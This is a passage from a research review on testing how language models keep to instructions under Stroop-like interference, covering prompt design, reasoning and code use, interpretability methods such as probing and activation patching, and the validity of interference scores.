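People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one anyway. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open-weight models. Each prompt contained a topic and an instruction not to mention a certain word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt had farm animals as its topic, banned the word "sheep" and continued with text about cows and pigs. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to produce the banned word next.

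They report a rebound, meaning that the ban made the word more likely, in every model except GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or none. But their main measure compares the word's probability at each point with its probability after the longest stretches of text, and a word that has just appeared often stays more likely for a while even without a ban. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and type of text, the effect fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths, a pattern that a recent mention would also produce. This decline is also hard to reconcile with the abstract, which reports that longer distractors intensify the rebound.

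The study's neutral condition leaves out the whole instruction, including the banned word. Comparing the two conditions therefore can't separate the effect of naming a word from the effect of forbidding it.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts that each banned one word, such as a question about the capital of France that banned "Paris". The ban made the word less likely when models obeyed, but when they failed it had reduced the probability much less or not at all, and had sometimes raised it. The models gave more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes. Naming a forbidden word can therefore make a model more likely to use it, but this is not the usual reason for failure.

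Neither study closely matches the Stroop prompt. The instruction "Ignore the written word" could make "green" more likely only by directing the model to that word in the picture, because the instruction itself doesn't contain "green". A tester can check for this effect by adding instructions to the prompt one sentence at a time.

| Instruction | Mentions a word? | Forbids reading it? |
|---|---|---|
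| Name the ink colour. | No | No |
| The background is white. Name the ink colour. | No | No |
| The ink forms a word. Name the ink colour. | Yes | No |
| The ink forms a word. Ignore it. Name the ink colour. | Yes | Yes |

If accuracy drops when the prompt mentions a word but not when it mentions the background, mentioning the word is probably the cause. If accuracy drops only when the prompt includes "Ignore it", the instruction to ignore the word is the more likely cause.

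The tester should write at least ten versions of the final request and use each in all four rows. Comparing matched prompts removes much of the variation caused by the request itself. The scores of the nine prompts above have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If unmatched prompts varied this much, the 95 percent interval around the difference between two groups would be about plus or minus 13 points, even with 30 wordings in each group.

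### When the model knows the test

Textbooks, research papers and websites describe the Stroop task, usually with the rule and examples. In the test without instructions reported in PNAS Nexus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the task but still made mistakes, so recognition does not guarantee correct answers. We can't tell whether recognition helped, because there was no comparable list that the model failed to recognise.

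A model that recognizes the test could score higher because the usual description of the task supplies the rule. For example, a model that has stopped following the tester's instruction could still name the ink color because that is what people do in a Stroop task. The score would then reflect a learned routine, which is weaker evidence that the model can keep to new instructions.

Recognising the test could also lower a model's score. Descriptions of the task emphasise that people make mistakes, and a model may imitate those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues made this more likely by naming the task in the prompt that asked GPT-4o for human-like errors. A model may also answer the standard version of a task when the tester has changed it, for example by naming the ink colour when the instruction is to read the word.

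Keeping Stroop items secret, a common way to keep answers out of a model's training data, offers little protection because ten colours allow only 90 incongruent combinations of word and ink. Teker and colleagues used all 90.

A simple check is to begin half of the conversations with "This is the Stroop task" and the other half with "This is the second task". If the name changes the score, recognising the task affects performance. If the score stays the same, the model may have recognised the task without the name, so the tester also needs a version that looks unfamiliar.

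### A new rule for an old conflict

The unfamiliar version should still trigger the habit of reading the word but change the rule. For example, the tester could tell the model to say "horse" when the background is striped and "dog" when it is dotted, then show the word DOG on stripes. The correct answer is "horse", but a model that just reads the word will say "dog". The neutral version shows the word TABLE on stripes.

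A tester can rename too many of the features. If invented labels replace both the words and the colours, the test may no longer have a prepotent response, because the model has had no practice with the labels.

New rules can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the conflict. Webb (2025) considered this possibility for letter puzzles with altered rules. GPT-4 solved them at roughly human level when it could write and run code to keep track of positions, so its difficulty seems to have been with counting rather than with unfamiliar puzzles.

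The tester therefore needs neutral and conflict trials in both versions. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Neutral | Conflict | Loss in percentage points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ink colours | 98% | 90% | 8 | 1.69 |
| Striped and dotted backgrounds | 88% | 60% | 28 | 1.59 |

Conflict lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by almost the same amount in the familiar and new versions. It lowers accuracy by far more percentage points in the new version because the new rule is harder, so the model is less accurate even without conflict. The difference would be convincing evidence that familiarity helps the model handle conflict only if it appeared on both scales.

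### Writing out the steps

With reasoning models, testers can also compare performance on the same task with and without written steps. In the letter flanker test by de Langis and colleagues, reasoning raised the accuracy of a Llama model and a Qwen model to above 90 percent on incongruent rows.

The two Llama models differed in training as well as in reasoning, because the reasoning version had learned from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen comparison would be a fairer test if it used one model with reasoning switched on and off, as the paper's text says, but the results table lists an older Qwen model.

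Reasoning helped much less on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The participant matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The only feedback is whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. The table gives accuracy with the three kinds of prompt.

| | Basic instructions | With strategy | Strategy under headings |
|---|---|---|---|
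| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 28% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 14% | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen2 7B | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 47% | 53% | 22% |

Healthy adults score about 77 percent. Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give about 33 percent, so several of these scores are no better than guessing. The Qwen models also come from different generations, so reasoning may not have caused the improvement.

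The strategy was to keep a rule after "correct" and try a different one after "incorrect". After each rule change, a model that followed it would get the first card wrong, then have an even chance of finding the right rule on each later card, so it would make about two mistakes. With 10 to 15 cards per rule, its accuracy would be about 80 to 87 percent. The reasoning models had this strategy in their input and still scored between 22 and 53 percent.

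Their written steps show some of what went wrong. Many responses ran past the 30,000-token limit without finishing, and others contained invented cards. After feedback that a choice was correct, Qwen3 8B wrote "But maybe the rule changed?", although its instructions were to keep using a successful rule. Written reasoning can help a model follow its instructions, but it can also lead the model away from them. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do much better.

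### Answers without written steps

In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) tried to measure what models can do before they write anything. Their benchmark is inspired by the Stroop task, but the habit the model must override is replying in the language of the prompt. In a typical item, the model must answer an unrelated question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The first words of the reply show which sum the model treated as larger.

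Hagendorff and Fabi tested 18 models on 4,000 items covering eight kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and judgements about other people's beliefs. They left out reasoning models and limited each reply to 10 tokens. The correct language was never English. GPT-4.5 did best, with about 75 percent correct, followed by Grok-2 with 67 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22 percent and Llama 4 Scout 12 percent.

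A wrong answer can mean that the model failed to solve the problem, or that it solved the problem but still replied in English. Hagendorff and Fabi also ran a smaller set of 800 items in which replying in English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5 percent. They take this as evidence against shortcuts, but a model that ignored the problems and always replied in English would score 100 percent on these items and zero on the original ones.

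A model whose answers don't depend on the problems will average 50 percent across the two versions, whichever language it favours. An average above 50 percent shows that the problems influenced its answers, and the gap between the versions shows how strongly it favours English. The items with English answers work like congruent trials, and the original items work like incongruent trials.

Another experiment shows why the correct answer should vary. The models received increasingly difficult sums, and the correct language was again never English. GPT-4o mini averaged 86 percent, compared with 40 percent on the main benchmark, and its score fell by only 10 points as the sums got harder. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it used a shortcut, since it could have done well simply by avoiding English.

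The benchmark is therefore good evidence that some models can solve a simple problem and override a default without writing out steps. It is much weaker evidence of how well they keep to a goal, because each item is separate and many errors could come from difficulty with the problem itself.

### When the model runs code

A model can avoid the conflict between word and colour by using a program that looks up the colour of the pixels without processing the word. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 did this. Patel told Dolan that some of the models used code only some of the time, but tended to get everything right when they did.

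This inconsistency can make an average misleading. If a model scores 20 percent without code and 100 percent with it, and uses code in 30 percent of runs, its average is 44 percent, which doesn't reflect its accuracy with either method. Testers should turn off code or report runs with and without it separately.

The software around a model can also change the conditions during a test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model based partly on how complex the request is and whether it needs tools. A list of 40 words might therefore go to the reasoning model while a list of 5 goes to the fast one. Smaller versions of the models take over once users reach their limit, so later trials might use a different model from earlier ones. Testers should choose a specific model and setting, and record the tokens and tools used in every reply.

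### Does writing the goal down count as keeping it?

Patel argues that using a strategy to avoid the urge to read the word defeats the purpose of the Stroop task. In the interview with Dolan, Patel compares a model's use of written reasoning and code to the ways people can cheat, such as saying the answer aloud, blurring their vision or using a tool. On this view, a perfect score with such help hides a weakness in the underlying model that will matter more as goals become more complex.

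One reply is that a model that writes down its goal to stay on task is still keeping to that goal. People use notes and checklists for the same purpose, and we don't usually say they have abandoned their goals. Someone who relies on an AI system to follow instructions will also care more about whether it succeeds than whether it had to write something first.

Patel's comparison works well for code, because reading pixel values removes the word just as blurring it does. It works less well for written reasoning. To write "the ink is red" when shown GREEN in red ink, the model still has to name the ink despite the competing word, only earlier in the reply. Restating the rule doesn't remove the conflict either, since people in the reminder experiments said the rule aloud and still made Stroop errors.

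A tester can look for the conflict between word and ink colour in the model's written reasoning by recording the first colour the model gives for the ink. If the word "green" is printed in another colour and the model writes "the ink is green" before checking and correcting itself, it followed the word at first and then recovered. The tester needs access to the full reasoning, which some companies hide.

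The results from de Langis and colleagues give some support to both sides. On the flanker task, writing out the steps nearly eliminated errors. On card sorting, models wrote at length and still failed to apply a simple strategy, which is consistent with Patel's warning about more complex goals.

### Choosing the condition

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different questions as one. The table matches each question with the condition that can answer it.

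| Question | Condition to use |
|---|---|
| Can the model follow the instruction without written help? | Short replies, with reasoning and code turned off |
| Can it recover from the conflict by working through the item? | The same model and items, with reasoning on and code off |
| Will the system people actually use get the answer right? | Normal settings, with a record of the reasoning and tools used |
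| Does the score depend on recognising the test? | A new rule that still opposes reading, with its own neutral trials |
| Does the score depend on the phrasing? | Matched prompts that differ by one sentence |

Users can't turn off reasoning in some models. The tester can set these models to the lowest reasoning level and report how much they wrote, but the result won't show how they perform without written steps.

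Users need to know if a system passes only with reasoning on, because it may stop following the same instruction when someone lowers the reasoning setting to save money or when a router sends the request to a faster model.

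## Looking for the goal inside the model

All the tests so far work from a model's output, meaning its answers, its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to different words. A tester can use these to estimate how often a model loses its goal, but can't check whether the goal was still active on the trial that went wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' network, either a weak task unit or a strong word pathway could produce the same wrong answer, and a tester had to look at the units to tell which was responsible.

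Researchers can look inside an open-weight model in a similar way. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Attention heads, which are parts of the layers, bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers can record the activations, or change them and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. For example, when the word GREEN appears in red ink, a probe might detect whether the instruction was to name the ink or to read the word. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model.

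Ablation means switching off part of a model. For example, when Cohen and colleagues' network is shown the word "green" in red ink, switching off its colour-naming unit changes its answer from "red" to "green".

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A tester shows the model a picture of the word "green" in red ink twice, first with the instruction to name the ink color and then with the instruction to read the word. The tester then repeats the second run with some activations copied from the first. If the answer changes from "green" to "red", the copied activations affect the answer, but they could represent either the task of naming the ink color or just the answer "red".

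Steering adds the same set of numbers to the model's activations on every trial. A tester might average the activations under the ink-naming instruction, subtract the average under the word-reading instruction, and add the difference while the model is reading words. If the model starts to name inks, the difference probably contains something like a task signal.

### Switching off part of a model during a Stroop task

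Hu used ablation to look for the source of the sequence effect in InternVL 3.5 4B, the model that named the second ink more accurately when the first word was also incongruent. The analysis used transcoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which should be active at a time.

To find features related to conflict, Hu averaged each feature's activity over images with two incongruent words (II) and subtracted its average over images with a congruent word followed by an incongruent one (CI). Hu then grouped features that tended to become active together. One group, in layers 24 and 25, was more active on II images. Setting its features to zero raised the error rate on the second word:

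| First word | Errors before | Errors after | Rise in points | Ratio | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent (CI) | 17.5% | 59.2% | 41.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Incongruent (II) | 2.5% | 20.8% | 18.3 | 8.3 | 2.3 |

Hu reports the increases as ratios, which suggest that the ablation did much more damage after an incongruent word. In percentage points, the damage appears greater after a congruent word. In log-odds, the two increases are similar, and the gap of 0.4 between them is well within sampling error if the figures come from one set of 120 CI and 360 II images.

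The error rates after the ablation also indicate that most of the sequence effect comes from outside this group. If the group produced the effect, removing it should have made the model about equally accurate after either kind of first word. But the model still made errors on 59.2 percent of CI images and only 20.8 percent of II images. In log-odds, the advantage after an incongruent word shrank only from 2.1 to 1.7. The group seems to matter for naming the ink of conflicting words in general.

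It is also unclear whether the group has anything to do with the goal. The ablation barely affected congruent second words, which Hu treats as a sign that the damage was specific to conflict. But a model that could no longer identify ink colours would still get congruent words right by reading them.

The stray answers suggest that the ablation did broader damage. Afterwards, the model sometimes repeated the word "ink" instead of naming the second colour, which it had never done before. If it had only switched to reading, it would have answered with the printed word. The ablated features are active in many unrelated contexts and have no clear description, and Hu suggests that they serve general functions. By contrast, the features Hu found for the colour red and the word RED were easy to interpret, because most of their top-activating texts mentioned the colour.

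Another uncertainty comes from the transcoders, which other researchers had built for Qwen 3 4B, the language model inside InternVL. Training on images changed that model's weights, so the transcoders may describe its activations less accurately. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) gives some reason to expect them to carry over. It reports that task vectors, which are activations that can make a model perform a task without any instruction in its input, still worked when moved from a language model to the vision-language model built from it. Hu argues that the large effect of the ablation shows that the borrowed features are meaningful. It does show that they affect the output, but removing an arbitrary set of very active features might also change the output.

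The most important missing control is to ablate random groups with the same number of features, in the same layers and with similar levels of activity. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar control when studying how irrelevant context influences answers. Switching off 2 to 4 percent of the attention heads reduced the average influence to 0.05 on the study's scale, while switching off an equal number of random heads left it essentially unchanged at 2.01.

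A tester should also run the ablation on neutral items, such as XXXX in red ink. If errors rise there too, the ablation has damaged colour naming itself. Another check is to use the same images but instruct the model to read the words, since it should need little help to ignore the ink colour. The tester could also set each feature to its average value instead of zero. Setting a feature that is nearly always active to zero may cause errors just by putting the model in an unusual state.

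### Restoring a margin with patches

Wang used activation patching to find which parts of a prompt lower the margin when a familiar word has a temporary meaning. In one item, "small" means "big" and the distractor is "tiny".

Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the word being defined, the target word in the definition ("big") and the defined word where it appears again in the question. The measure of success was the share of the lost margin that came back:

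*R* = (patched margin − conflict margin) ÷ (neutral margin − conflict margin)

If the margin is 10 in the neutral prompt, 6 in the conflict prompt and 9 after patching, *R* is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the margin fully recovered, and a value below 0 means the patch reduced it further.

| Model | *R*, all three positions | *R*, without the target word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.89 |
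| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.06 | 0.87 |

Part of this recovery is expected because the two prompts differ only in the defined word, so patching both of its positions in an early layer is almost the same as typing the neutral word into the prompt. Patching the target word is more informative. That word is "big" in both prompts, so its activations differ only because of the words around it, yet adding its activations to the patch raised recovery in all five models.

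Wang then replaced only the target word's activations with those from a different item, the donor. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and average recovery was below zero in every model. Recovery fell because the donor patch lowered the target's score as well as the distractor's. In Gemma 2 2B, the matching patch lowered the distractor's score by 3.7 and raised the target's by 0.2, so the margin grew by 3.9. The donor patch lowered the distractor's score by 6.0 and the target's by 8.0, so the margin shrank by 2.0.

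Weakening the distractor is therefore not enough if the correct answer also loses support. This could also happen in a Stroop task. An intervention that makes "green" less likely could make "red", the ink color, less likely too, so the tester has to check that "red" kept its support.

The donors usually came from items with a different correct answer. A patch from an item whose target is "cold" might therefore fail because it carries "cold" instead of "big", rather than because it breaks the link between "small" and "big". Wang notes that separating these explanations would require a donor with the same target. The experiment also used only items on which the model had shown interference, and only opposite meanings, where a stronger prior preference did not predict more interference.

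These patches show where the competing meanings affect the answer, but not whether the model kept the instruction to use the temporary meaning, because that instruction was the same in both prompts.

### The directions of words and inks in CLIP

Teker and colleagues looked inside CLIP, which chose captions that matched the printed word even when the task was to describe the ink colour. CLIP turns each image into a single vector, which is a list of numbers. The researchers estimated a vector for each word from all the images containing it, and one for each ink colour in the same way.

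The word vectors had an average length of 6.36 and the ink vectors 2.99. The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Changing red ink to blue means subtracting one ink vector and adding another. If both have the average length, the change has a length of

2.99 × √(2 − 2 × 0.79) = 1.94

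If the word vectors were equally similar to one another, changing a word would move the image vector by about 4.12, more than twice as far. Teker and colleagues found that the word vectors were more distinct, so the real difference is larger.

They then steered CLIP by making these changes and checked whether the edited image matched the new caption better than the old one. Changing the word succeeded for every pair of colours, while changing the ink succeeded for 36.67 percent. This fits the geometry, but the test also favours words because CLIP tends to prefer a caption that contains the printed word. In the researchers' illustration, the picture shows RED in red ink, and changing only the ink leaves the word RED in place. They add that their method may underestimate how well steering works for colour if CLIP spreads colour information more widely than their vectors capture.

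Neither result is evidence about a goal, because CLIP receives no instruction and its image vector is the same whether the captions are about words or inks. Teker and colleagues measured something like the strength of the two pathways in Cohen and colleagues' network, but CLIP has no task units. Their results could help explain why a vision-language model that uses CLIP starts with a strong word signal. Any goal in such a model would have to be in a part that receives the instruction.

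### The same pictures under two instructions

To look for a goal, a tester needs to keep the pictures the same and change the instruction, so that any difference inside the model must come from the instruction. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) did this with photographs and false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters to report either what was in the image or what the caption said.

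Accuracy fell in almost every case when the image and caption conflicted, and most wrong answers named the object from the source the question hadn't asked about. Yet the models had taken in the right answer. On one of the image sets, probes could identify both the pictured object and the object in the caption with high accuracy after the early layers, whichever one the question asked about. Other probes could tell from the activations whether the image and caption agreed.

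Hua and colleagues then measured which source dominated the activations. They sorted the trials into clusters with similar activations and checked whether the clusters matched the pictures or the captions. The more the requested source dominated, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94. But this figure comes from the last layer, where the model's answer is nearly fixed. Activations there may cluster by caption simply because the model is about to name the object in the caption.

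Their intervention provides better evidence. They multiplied the output of individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL by 10 and found heads with different roles. The table shows accuracy on the photographs they used to find these heads.

| | Asked about the image | Asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| "Router" head amplified | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image head amplified | 96.3% | 55.0% |
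| Caption head amplified | 73.5% | 96.3% |

The image and caption heads strengthen one source regardless of the question, like a stronger pathway in Cohen and colleagues' network. The router head strengthens whichever source the question asks about, as a task unit would. But on another set of photographs, amplifying the router head raised the model's accuracy at naming the pictured object only from 34.5 to 44.5 percent. Hua and colleagues also did not test whether the head was less active when the model answered incorrectly, so we cannot say that those errors reflect a lost goal.

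### Separating the task from the answer

A patch from a run in which the model correctly said "red" may carry that answer along with the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) avoided this problem in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Their prompts stated whether certain links between points were present, and an instruction told the model which of two facts to check. On some prompts, the two possible instructions called for opposite answers, which they compare to incongruent trials.

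Researchers calculated a task vector from the average difference in activations between two instructions. They used only prompts on which both instructions had the same answer, so the difference could reflect the task but not a particular answer. When they added this vector to the activations of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, the models switched to the fact that the other instruction asks for, although the written instruction stayed the same. Attention heads in later layers also began to respond to that fact.

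The same method would work for a Stroop task. Congruent images have the same answer whether the model names the ink or reads the word, so a tester could calculate a task vector from them and apply it to incongruent images. Mohapatra and Bassett's study can't replace this experiment, because neither of their facts was a habitual answer that the models had to resist.

### A task that is present but inactive

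Even when a probe finds the right task in the activations, the task may not be controlling the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models examples of a task, such as finding antonyms. A probe could identify the task at almost every token they tested after the first example. But when they copied activations into a prompt with no examples, usually only those from the token just before an answer made the model do the task. In some cases the effect also faded over longer answers, especially when the answer combined several unrelated subtasks.

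In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues gave OLMo 2 models the same question with different instructions, such as to name an animal's typical colour or to say whether it can fly. A probe identified the instruction with more than 98 percent accuracy, even in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers conclude that those models could already represent the task, but learned only in later training to use this representation to select how they process the question.

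When a model's activations encode an instruction that has no effect on its answers, the failure resembles goal neglect. Researchers who used only a probe in a Stroop experiment could easily find "name the ink" in the activations on every wrong trial and wrongly conclude that the model had kept its goal.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. So if patching a single layer has no effect, the tester should try combinations of layers before concluding that the instruction has no influence.

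### Repairing a weak task signal

There is some direct evidence that a weak task signal causes errors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found attention heads whose output translates into words describing the task, such as "opposite" when the model has to give an antonym. These heads were more active on prompts the model answered correctly. Replacing their activity on failed prompts with a scaled-up average from successful ones corrected some errors.

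Other errors showed signs of a competing task. One prompt asked for the company behind a product but included the example "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which also fits the task of naming the product's country. Prompts like this weakened the heads for naming the producer and strengthened those for naming the country. In a Stroop task, the equivalent would be a weaker signal for naming the ink color and a stronger one for reading the word.

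However, scaling up a signal can make a lost competition look like a lost goal. In Cohen and colleagues' network, suppose the word's link to the answer has a strength of 4.6. With the task signal at full strength, support is 0.90 for "red" and 0.93 for "green", so the network loses the competition even though its goal is fully active. Raising the signal to 1.5 times its normal strength increases support for "red" to 0.99 and corrects the answer. A tester who saw only the correction might conclude that the signal had been too weak. A patch meant to diagnose a lost goal should therefore restore the signal only to its level on successful trials.

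### Putting the experiment together

No published study appears to combine these methods in a Stroop task, but each method already exists. The tester would show an open-weight vision-language model one coloured word at a time in two long conversations, with the instruction to name the inks in one and read the words in the other. The earlier answers in each conversation should follow its instruction, so that copied errors don't affect the results.

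1. Train a probe on congruent images to tell the two instructions apart, using the activations just before each answer. Both instructions have the same answer on these images, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting the answer. All the earlier words in these conversations should be congruent too, because otherwise the earlier answers would reveal the task.

2. Test the probe on wordings and colours that were not in its training. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used 200 versions of each instruction, which makes it less likely that a probe just recognises particular words.

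3. Apply the probe to every incongruent item, and compare trials on which the model named the ink with those on which it read the word. The best comparisons use the same image, which the model may get right early in the conversation and wrong later.

4. On the wrong trials, patch in the average activations for "name the ink" from early, successful congruent trials at the same point in the prompt. Measure the change in the margin, with separate scores for the ink colour and the word.

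The combination of the probe and the patch then narrows down the explanation for each kind of error:

| Task found by the probe | Effect of a normal-strength patch | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, or neither | The model names the ink | It lost the goal |
| Naming the ink | The model names the ink | The instruction was present but too weak or inactive |
| Naming the ink | No change | The goal was active but the word won |
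| Reading, or neither | No change | Unclear; the patch may have missed the relevant activations |

The third row is convincing only if the patch also makes the model name inks when the written instruction is to read the words, at least on items where the model can name the ink easily. A patch from an unrelated instruction, such as one to count the letters, should not have this effect, and neither should a random change of the same size. The patch should also not change answers to congruent items.

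Strong models may make too few errors to analyse. The tester can then check whether the task signal is weaker on correct trials with small margins than on those with large margins.

### Following the goal through a long list

A long list also raises the question of how an instruction at the start still affects the fortieth answer. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues studied this in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as it wrote multi-step programs. They found 122 attention heads that carried information about the next step before the model started writing it. Transplanting this information from one programming language into another made the model carry out the same step in the new language.

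The researchers argue that the model repeatedly reads the task description and compares it with what it has already written, rather than carrying a goal forward from token to token. Information has to move up at least one layer each time it passes to a later token, so a goal carried this way would soon run out of layers. When the researchers changed what the attention heads read from the description partway through a step, the model switched to a different step.

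If a Stroop list works in the same way, the model would lose its goal when it fails to read the instruction again or gives it too little weight. A tester could replace the "name the ink" activations that the relevant heads read with those for "read the word", once at item 5 and once at item 30. If the swap makes the model read the word at item 5 but has no effect at item 30, the model has probably stopped using the instruction by then. It may be relying on its earlier answers instead, which could keep it on the right task or the wrong one.

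Ablation could give a misleading result. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked nearly all the other heads in the upper layers from reading the next step's description, the 122 heads were enough for the model to carry out the step. But when they blocked those 122 heads instead, the model still did nearly as well as before, so other heads could evidently replace them. Performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250. A Stroop tester who switches off a few heads and sees no change therefore can't conclude that those heads play no part in keeping the goal.

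In a reasoning model, the tester also has to decide when to probe. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the activations contained information about its surroundings and longer-term plans. Afterwards, the information was more narrowly about the next move. A probe placed just before a Stroop answer could therefore miss a goal that had already guided the reasoning. The tester should also probe before the reasoning starts and when the model first names a colour.

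## Checking interference scores against other goal-keeping tasks

An interference score is useful as a measure of goal maintenance only if models that show little interference also tend to keep to their instructions on other tasks. A model that names ink colours reliably may still fail to end a report with the sentence its user asked for. Psychologists check whether a test's scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and whether they predict behaviour outside the test (predictive validity). In people, Stroop and flanker scores have a poor record on both.

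### Weak correlations in people

Salthouse gave 265 people two versions of the flanker task that differed only in whether they used arrows or letters. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports that both versions produced a clear flanker effect, but the two effects had a correlation of 0.03, so how much the arrows distracted someone barely predicted how much the letters did.

People's congruency effects on different conflict tasks are only weakly correlated. Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability*, combined seven datasets in which people did two or more conflict tasks, including Stroop and flanker tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.14 for congruency effects in reaction time and 0.13 for those in errors.

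Noise explains some of the weak correlation between tasks, because differences between conditions are often unreliable, as in the reliability paradox. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, noise would halve the correlation between them, so an observed correlation of 0.14 would correspond to a true one of 0.28. According to *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, weak correlations therefore do not prove that the tasks rely on separate mechanisms.

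Strong correlations would not prove a shared mechanism either. Hedge and colleagues fitted a mathematical model that separates how a person handles conflict from their general speed and caution. Between tasks, caution correlated at 0.54 and processing speed at 0.32, but each of the two measures of conflict handling correlated at only 0.04. The model estimated one of those two measures poorly in most tasks. The researchers then simulated people whose handling of conflict correlated at 0.7 across two Stroop tasks, and the reaction-time effects correlated at only 0.21. When only speed and caution were correlated across the simulated tasks, the effects sometimes correlated even more strongly.

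The evidence on predictive validity is also discouraging. In *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity*, Paap, Anders-Jefferson and colleagues (2020) gave 201 students four conflict tasks and questionnaires about self-control and impulsivity. Neither trait predicted a combined interference score from three of the tasks, while fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, did. Questionnaires are an imperfect guide to behavior, but the result doesn't support treating interference as a measure of everyday self-control.

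In language models, general capability could make scores on unrelated tests correlate, as speed and caution do in people. A tester should therefore not call a Stroop or flanker score a measure of "inhibition" in general.

### What scores on 13 tasks have in common

Hou and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for shared variation in their 54 models' scores on all 13 CogBattery tasks. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Two components captured more variation than they would in shuffled data.

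The first dimension accounted for 39 percent of the variation and had a correlation of 0.797 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so larger models tended to do better on many tasks at once. The second dimension was only slightly stronger than chance would produce, and in a related analysis, the second dimension was unstable when the researchers resampled the model families.

The researchers had also sorted the tasks into five groups by the ability psychologists designed them to test. The cognitive control group contained Stroop, flanker and go/no-go, a task in which the model must respond to one colour and hold back for others. If cognitive control is a real ability in models, a model's flanker and go/no-go scores should help predict its Stroop score beyond what its general level predicts.

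To test this, Hou and colleagues left out one model family at a time and predicted its scores from patterns in the others. Adding scores from tasks in the same group reduced the prediction error by 3.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −5.9 to 6.0. They then tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6 percent of these did at least as well.

The test was sensitive enough to detect grouping about as strong as in a human sample. In 97 of 100 simulations with grouping of that strength, no more than 5 percent of arbitrary groupings matched the real one. But the human estimate was uncertain. On the five tasks that both people and models had done, the strength of grouping did not differ reliably between them, so the results don't show that abilities are less organised in models than in people.

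The main analysis also used accuracy on the Stroop and flanker tasks, averaged across trial types, instead of the congruency effect. A model could score well on that measure because it handles conflict or because it does everything well. When the researchers used one key measure from each of 12 tasks, including the two congruency effects, they found a single shared dimension and still no reliable benefit from the groups. CogBattery therefore gives no reason to expect a model's Stroop interference to predict its performance on another control task.

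### Good memory, poor control

de Langis and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from six models, all from 2024. The models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. They recalled 92 to 99 percent of items in operation span, which mixes memorising with arithmetic, compared with about 53 percent for people. Yet the same models did much worse than people on the flanker and card-sorting tasks. The researchers report no human-like correlation between memory capacity and these executive tasks.

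The averages show that a good memory is not enough for good control, but not whether models with better memories also have better control. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to differ reliably from zero, so the study could have missed a strong relationship.

The published scores illustrate the problem. The table gives the correlation between each of three memory tasks and card-sorting accuracy, with the prompt that included strategy advice.

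| Memory task | Correlation with card sorting, six models |
|---|---|
| Repeating 15 digits backwards | 0.74 |
| Reading span (judging sentences while memorising words) | 0.12 |
| Operation span | −0.12 |

Even the interval around 0.74 runs from about −0.17 to 0.97. Scores on the digit task may also agree with card-sorting scores only because larger models did better on both. The evidence is too weak to show whether memory and control are linked in models.

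### Instructions that come due later

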